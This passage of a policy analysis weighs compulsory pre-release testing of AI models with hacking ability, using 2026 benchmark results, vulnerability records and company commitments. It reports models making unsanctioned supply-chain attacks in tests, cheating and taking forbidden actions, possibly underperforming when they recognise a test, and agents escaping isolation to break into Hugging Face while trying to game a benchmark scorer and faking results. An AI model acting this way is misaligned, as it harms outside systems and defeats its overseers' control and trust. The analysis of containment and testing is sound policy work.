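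Escalation has a weakness when the first offence can be a catastrophe. A factory regulator can respond to a small spill before there is a large one. But once a company has published the parameters of a hacking model, a heavier penalty later won't bring the copies back. There is a good case for starting some way up the pyramid for open-weight models, with a compulsory test before the first release. Starting with persuasion is less risky for models on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict them later.

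Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, since a regulator that negotiates constantly with the same firms may adopt their views. They wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in the negotiations. A classified benchmark makes that information harder to share, although a few outsiders with security clearances could fill the role.

### Mild rules now or harsh rules later

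When Trump called off the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the order's opponents were working against their own interests. They predicted that someone would eventually release a model that finds and exploits zero-days at scale, and that a White House under great political pressure would then improvise an "indiscriminate and panicked" response. In their view, the industry would do better to accept a careful process while it can still argue about the details.

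This argument appeals to the companies' own interests, so it doesn't depend on their caring about hospitals. A disaster would plausibly lead to a harsh law, but it is less clear that a mild scheme would prevent such a law. That probably depends on whether the model that caused the disaster had been reviewed. If its developer had declined a voluntary review, Congress could take the moderate step of making review compulsory. If testers had reviewed the model and missed the danger, legislators might well decide that testing was useless and go straight to licensing.

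Since Trump eventually signed a version of the order, the argument now applies mainly to Congress, but it also applies to the people who made it. A commentary published by LawAI criticizes writers who accept in principle that catastrophic AI risks need targeted rules, then oppose the bills that would provide them. Its main example is Frazier's article against New York's RAISE Act, and it also mentions a 2024 article in which Rozenshtein and a co-author urged Congress to override all state regulation of AI. Someone can consistently want a federal process and dislike a state one. But until a better bill passes, waiting for one has the same effect as opposing regulation.

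## What controlled tests show about models' hacking ability

Whether a review before release is worthwhile depends on how likely a new model is to cause a serious attack. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly. Controlled tests measure what a model can do when told to hack something, and scores rose very quickly in 2026. These scores are good evidence that the danger is real, but a rather poor basis for deciding which models should pass a review.

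### Ways to measure hacking ability

The cheapest test is an isolated challenge, often called capture-the-flag, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable program. Testers can run hundreds of these and check the answers automatically. UK AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need, from some technical background to ten or more years in cybersecurity. A high score shows that a model has the individual skills an attacker needs, but not that it can combine them over many hours.

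A cyber range tests hacking skills in combination. The model starts with a small foothold in a simulated network and tries to take over the rest. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Testers can also see how far a failed attempt got. However, the designers of The Last Ones built in a route through the network, the range has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

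Testers can also have a model search real software for unknown flaws, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. Finding one is strong evidence of hacking ability, because the model can't have seen the answer in its training data. If the model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, since there may have been no flaws to find or the testers may have stopped too soon.

Finally, researchers can randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model, set both the same task and compare the results. This method comes closest to measuring how much a model adds to the threat, because the other group still has search engines and ordinary hacking tools. But such trials are slow, and a result for novices may not hold for professional criminals. The results below all come from tests of models working alone, so they don't show how much a practised attacker would gain from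 using one.

### Ranges that stopped being hard

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute. A year later, the institute's testers found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Anthropic's apparent lead that April had therefore largely disappeared within weeks.

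The ranges show the same rise:

| Model | Range | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

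*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results. The rise from three completions to six could be luck, because there were so few attempts. The May version also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that the April version had failed to finish, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

Zero Energy is a much harder range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with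 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The institute's chief executive said he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses three caveats. The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows that good network design alone no longer keeps such a model out when nobody is watching, but not that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a well-run company.

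Small improvements at each step can explain the jump from no completions to a perfect record in one generation, because a model has to get through every stage of a range to finish it. If a model completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time, it finishes the whole range 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%, of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but this compounding explains why a range that seemed safe from models can become easy for them within months.

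Models also improved faster than the institute forecast. It measures the length of the tasks models can finish alone by how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

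### What developers find in their own models

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability against thresholds it wrote, the highest being "Critical". It concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level after the model broke through a browser's defences and took full control of a hardened operating system in internal tests. OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. A voluntary test can therefore lead a developer to restrain itself, at least when the developer wrote the threshold and ran the test.

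Irregular, an outside company, reported a slightly weaker result than OpenAI did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. Both findings may be correct, since the two companies may have chosen different targets or meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's own staff may have tried harder. A regulator that had seen only one of the findings could have reached a different decision.

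Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on isolated challenges. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, against 51% for Sol. An undefended range like Zero Energy doesn't test evasion, so the range results probably overstate how much the model has improved at attacking a network monitored by competent people.

Another problem with public tests is that models may have seen the answers in training. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models try to build the most powerful exploit they can from each of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, which could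 explain some of the drop. A threshold based on the old version could not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a more capable model, because GPT-6 Astra already has the maximum score.

### CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that a Beijing company released on 16 June. It also gives scores for several American models, with the developers' outer safeguards disabled. The second test below is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

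| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind on the challenges, a gap that could be due to chance. A legal threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would have covered only Mythos Preview, while the same threshold on the challenges would have covered both models. Whoever chooses the test therefore strongly influences which companies face scrutiny.

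CAISI combines several tests into one score using a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek at 800 across five subjects, including hacking. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

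The DeepSeek evaluation also contains some of the best evidence for outside testing. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, which included unpublished tests and which CAISI had chosen before seeing any results. This supports independent testing, but not necessarily compulsory testing, since CAISI was able to download the model.

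### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best current estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on isolated challenges and seven months older on cyber ranges. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

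The next Chinese model narrowed the gap on some measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are now public, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. In a joint assessment with UK AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6, while the best American models reached 28.5. But open-weight models had not yet matched the skill at building exploits that made Mythos Preview alarming. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target on ExploitBench, where the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* recorded no verified successes in its tests on real software.

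Open-weight models trail the leading models by fewer months than before, but the gap in ability is about as large because the leaders are improving faster. This estimate assumes that open-weight models follow the leaders' path a few months later. When the length of tasks the leaders could handle doubled every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months left open-weight models handling tasks 42% to 59% as long. With doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves them at 36% to 55%. The shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare.

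The comparison also depends on price. At list prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker model about 71 times for the price of one run with the stronger. The extra attempts help only with tasks the weaker model occasionally solves.

The lag limits what scrutiny of American releases can achieve. Suppose an equivalent open-weight model will arrive 4 to 7 months after an American model is ready for sale, regardless of US policy. If the government tests the American model for one month and partners then spend two months patching before everyone else gets it, the partners have 3 to 6 months with the model before the open-weight equivalent appears, and everyone else has 1 to 4 months. That is enough time to be useful to a browser maker that can push out updates, but very little for a hospital with old equipment.

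UK AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the larger jumps that began in April. If it does, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November, would arrive between about March and June 2027.

### Ability and conduct

Tests of ability measure what a model can do when told to attack, while tests of conduct measure whether it attacks targets without authorisation. A more capable model does not necessarily behave worse.

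In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on how the model behaved during testing. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. The researchers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then looked for attacks on outsiders that the task did not permit. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the model could not reach any real system. The researchers also switched off the model's classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity, to see what it would attempt without them.

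GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate rose more than fourfold between the two models. The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios designed to reveal this behaviour, with a layer of protection removed, so it is not the rate ordinary customers would see.

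In OpenAI's own test of conduct, by contrast, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The two tests used different scenarios, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But OpenAI's launch announcement left out the British findings, so anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that Astra, the newer model, was simply better behaved.

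The June order's threshold for a covered frontier model is based on cyber capability rather than conduct, so a moderately capable model that attacks strangers could fall below it. Testing conduct is also risky for the testers. In July, agents that UK AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately given them internet access without explicitly telling them what they were forbidden to do there. The developer Simon Willison quotes the institute as saying it was unsure how far the model in the most serious case understood that real people were involved. If a mandate brings more testing, the government will need well-isolated laboratories for it.

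### Can a law rest on a score?

A high score is much better evidence of a model's hacking ability than a low one, because a model that can take over a hardened network may still fail if testers give it too few attempts, too little computing power or poor tools. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per run. The institute has since found that raising such limits changes both the scores and how fast the whole field appears to be advancing.

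Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. A tester could easily record that the model can't finish the range, even though an attacker paying $85 a run would expect to succeed after spending about $850. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, and few benchmarks allow nearly that many.

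Models also cheat, which can inflate their scores. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in UK AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Testers who don't read each run's records may credit a model with solving a problem that it avoided.

A model that recognises a test could instead perform below its ability. When UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra tracks how often the model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored, but OpenAI can count only the cases where the model writes that reasoning down. None of this shows that a leading model has hidden its hacking ability from a government. If one did, a licensing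 system would increase the damage, because the government would have approved the model based on a false result.

Even an accurate score doesn't measure the probability of harm, because harm also requires an attacker with a motive, access to the model and a way around its safeguards, as well as a victim who hasn't installed the patch or doesn't notice the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, but the chance of disaster could be small if access to the model is tightly controlled, or much larger if its weights leak.

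Given these limits, I think tests are better used to trigger precautions than as a pass mark. A high score is enough to justify warning defenders, tightening security and giving partners early access, which are all small burdens compared with a successful attack. A permanent ban is harder to justify on a score alone, and a low score should never be treated as proof that a model is safe. A licensing system would need much more precise tests than a duty to submit models for testing would.

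### Is 30 days enough?

A few weeks is probably enough time to run tests that already exist. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. CAISI finished assessing the GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, but the agencies called it preliminary and based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

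Thirty days is far too short to invent a new test. Zero Energy took five months to build and may already be too easy to rank the next generation of models. The NSA therefore has to keep developing harder tests, even when no model is waiting to be tested. Thirty days is also short for searching real software thoroughly.

The worry that developers will submit unfinished models is justified, since Mythos Preview improved noticeably within about a month. A good rule would require a quick retest after substantial further training. A longer review of the original version would not solve this problem and might make it worse by giving developers more time to change the model.

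### What outsiders lose when the benchmark is classified

A secret benchmark stays useful longer, as what happened to ExploitBench suggests. But published tests let outsiders catch mistakes and judge how much they matter. UK AISI disclosed the error in Zero Energy's setup, so readers could discount the result. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's published health scores in September after finding it had misconfigured the test. If the NSA made a similar mistake, a company could face extra scrutiny, or a dangerous model could escape it, without anyone outside the process knowing.

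Classification also makes it hard for another laboratory to repeat the work. The estimate of how far open-weight models lag is more credible because UK AISI and CAISI reached similar answers with different tests. Nobody can check the NSA's benchmark this way unless the agency shares it with a second team.

Much of this loss is avoidable. CAISI does not release the tasks in PortBench, its software engineering test, but it publishes a description of the test, the scores and the margins of error. The NSA could keep its targets secret and still publish how many attempts each model gets, how much computing power it may use, whether its safeguards are on and whether anyone defends the network. It could also have outside evaluators with security clearances rerun a sample of the tests.

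## What incidents and vulnerability records show

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. No one had asked the agents to attack a real company. This is the best-documented case of its kind, and it matters a good deal for deciding when scrutiny should take place. Records of software flaws are far broader but harder to interpret.

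### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given flaw into a working exploit. The agents ran with the usual safeguards off, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

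On 8 July some agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the third works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the server as an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 later joined the attack.

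The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, then used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

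The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the answers the benchmark expected. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. In its report, OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the records examined also contained faked commands or results, all of them small trials.

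OpenAI was slow to realise that it was connected to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's research systems and set off an alert, which led staff to discover the connection a day later. OpenAI then stopped the benchmark, shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the break-in to law enforcement. California later sued OpenAI.

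OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the staff on call traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

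OpenAI's disclosure is unusually candid for a company describing its own failure, but OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information, and the agreed questions did not cover whether its safeguards and response were adequate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

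They also admit that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

### A model that nobody planned to release

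About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that only a few of its staff used the research model and that it never intended to release the model. A rule requiring testing 21, 30 or 45 days before release would therefore never have applied to it.

The message board opened on the evening of 8 July, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day, after working closely with the government. However good the officials' review of GPT-5.6 was, another model, which they had no particular reason to ask about, did most of the damage.

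Testing the finished product might not have revealed the danger anyway. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. Their rate of attacks on systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. If this result holds up, a reviewer could have tested the product and truthfully reported that it behaved well.

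The proposals differ considerably in whether they cover a model that stays inside the company.

| Measure | Would it cover an internal model? |
|---|---|
| June order | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| September accord | Yes, through the company's own controls and auditor |
| Warner, July | No; the duty begins 21 days before the model goes on the market |
| Warner, September | Partly; access is tied to release, but security standards and incident reports could cover testing |
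| AI Kill Switch bill | Possibly, but an official would first have to learn of the danger |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | No; the duty applies before release |
| Amodei, November | Yes, through evaluators inside the company and a government power to block risky training |

California's SB 53, already in force, covers developers' internal use of their own models to a limited extent. It requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months, which is far too slow for an attack that lasted days.

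Quick incident reporting might have worked better. If the discovery of 5 July had counted as a reportable incident, officials would have heard by 8 July under a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act. That was three days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Under a 15-day deadline, officials would have heard by 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But the discovery might not have met any bill's definition of an incident, and officials might well have accepted OpenAI's view that it had fixed the problem.

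The break-in is therefore weak evidence for bills whose requirements depend on a model's release date, but much better evidence for rules about how companies isolate and monitor their tests and for letting outsiders see the warning signs.

Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI have also had smaller incidents during testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The fact that these incidents happened in testing does not mean that released models behave well, because testers keep detailed records and look for such behavior, while a customer may never notice that their agent has entered someone else's server.

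### Attackers who use commercial models

Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the model does what its user wants. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demand money to keep the data private.

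In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 organisations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The attackers succeeded against only a few of the targets. They had told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests, and they broke the job into pieces that looked harmless separately. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

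Both cases involved models that were already on sale and much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. A threshold set to catch Mythos Preview would almost certainly have missed these models. Testing before release could have shown that they could help an intruder, but not which users would lie to them.

Anthropic caught the attackers because they were using its servers, where it could watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. If they had run a downloaded open-weight model instead, no developer could have seen them. Published cases of misuse therefore come disproportionately from companies that monitor their users and choose to report what they find. A developer with no published cases may have better safeguards than Anthropic, or it may not be monitoring for misuse.

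### Many more known flaws, and a small share exploited

Researchers and software companies record flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one a number. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. A mid-year forecast described in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) was for roughly 66,000 in all of 2026. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI.

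Microsoft's monthly updates have grown even faster. On 13 October the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. Only one of the flaws was already being exploited, and at least 78 were rated critical. September's smaller batch contained 121 critical flaws, according to The Stack (2026), so much of October's extra volume may consist of less serious flaws.

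The number of exploited flaws has grown much less than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. That was 1.4 for every 100 flaws published, down from 1.9 a year earlier. The Next Web notes that exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%.

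If attackers were using AI to turn newly published flaws into exploits much faster, more attacks should occur soon after publication. VulnCheck (2026) counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. This is probably the best evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least up to June.

However, the number of exploited flaws can grow even if the percentage stays steady. Clubic reported that the exploited share was still about 1.4% in mid-November. If that applies to all 100,000 flaws, attackers had exploited about 1,400 of them. Subtracting the 495 exploited in the first half leaves about 900 in four and a half months, or 200 a month, compared with about 80 a month before July. If the 1.4% is only the first-half figure repeated, it isn't evidence of an increase. Anyone who cites the percentage as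 reassurance should also give the number of exploited flaws.

### The queue for repairs

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which is the best public record of how far fixes lag behind discoveries.

| Anthropic's count at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
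| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws has a patch, and critics put the share lower. In Anthropic's public ledger, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number marked fixed rose by only 15 between 8 September and 2 November, while the models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

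At that pace, clearing the 4,866 would take almost 50 years, which suggests both that maintainers are slow to fix flaws and that the ledger is slow to record the fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, says that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed". It also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 629 is therefore the better measure of open-source repairs, but neither number measures what Project Glasswing as a whole has achieved.

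The main bottleneck is people's time. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. Anthropic now sends some reports without an outside check, including to maintainers who ask for everything. Reports sent this way account for 3,225 of the 5,087, and some may be false alarms.

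This shifts the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic's reported accuracy of 94.2% doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, largely after finding that it had counted the same flaws more than once.

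Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service that does this, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But it has an interest in reporting a high rate, and 120 findings are much easier to check than 38,000.

Organisations then have to install the patches. Tenable (2026), summarising an annual study by Verizon, reports that attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. The median time to install a patch had risen from 32 days to 43. A 30-day government review would therefore end before half of these patches were installed, even if all were ready on the first day.

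These records show that models are finding real flaws in browsers, operating systems and encryption software, which supports the argument that compulsory review would hurt defenders by delaying their access to the models. Supporters of compulsory review can answer that thousands of known flaws are still unrepaired, so releasing a stronger model to everybody helps attackers before defenders have caught up.

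Both points are fair and lead to much the same practical conclusion. When too few people are available to check and install fixes, giving trusted partners longer access helps only if they have the staff to use it. Making the government's test compulsory wouldn't give them more staff. Money for maintainers, and the clearinghouse that the June order set up, address the shortage more directly, and neither requires deciding whether to make testing mandatory.

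### What the records leave out

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. Critics of the Mythos Preview announcement have emphasized this figure, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use AI themselves. It covers only flaws publicly credited to AI, which are mostly ones that defenders found and reported. Criminals don't request CVE numbers for the flaws they find with a model. The figure does show that attackers have little special interest in the flaws defenders find with AI.

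Attacks also go unreported or come to light years later. When investigators recover an exploit, they often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 campaigns to Claude because it had the conversations, which victims and police usually don't have.

The records also cannot show what would have happened under different rules. Low exploitation up to June could equally mean that the danger was exaggerated, that restricting Mythos Preview worked, or that attackers were doing well enough with old flaws and stolen passwords. The count of 495 exploited flaws is consistent with all three explanations, so it gives neither supporters nor opponents of a mandate a reason to change their minds.

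The outages of November 2026 show how easily people can suspect AI of causing an outage. Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA all had technical failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

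At least one incident had an indirect connection to AI. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A patch installed quickly can break the system it is supposed to protect, which is one reason hospitals and utilities often wait.

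## How well AI companies have kept voluntary promises

Voluntary scrutiny works only if companies do what they say they will. Fifteen AI companies made promises to the White House in 2023 and twenty did so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers have since scored both groups, and the leading developers scored much higher than the rest. But nearly all of the scores measure what companies publish about themselves, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it is.

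### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them, including Apple, which signed in 2024. Two researchers separately searched each company's own documents up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found public evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to "protect children", which didn't specify what would count.

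The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
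| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images mostly got full marks automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%.

The last row matters most for models that can hack, because someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without safeguards. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in a chart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests, while Google and Amazon each met one. Meta met none, but in 2024 it was giving away its main models' weights, so it had less to protect.

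A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences, and apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. The score is therefore decent evidence that outsiders couldn't tell how well companies guarded their weights, but only weak evidence that companies guarded them badly. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each test, which suggests the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

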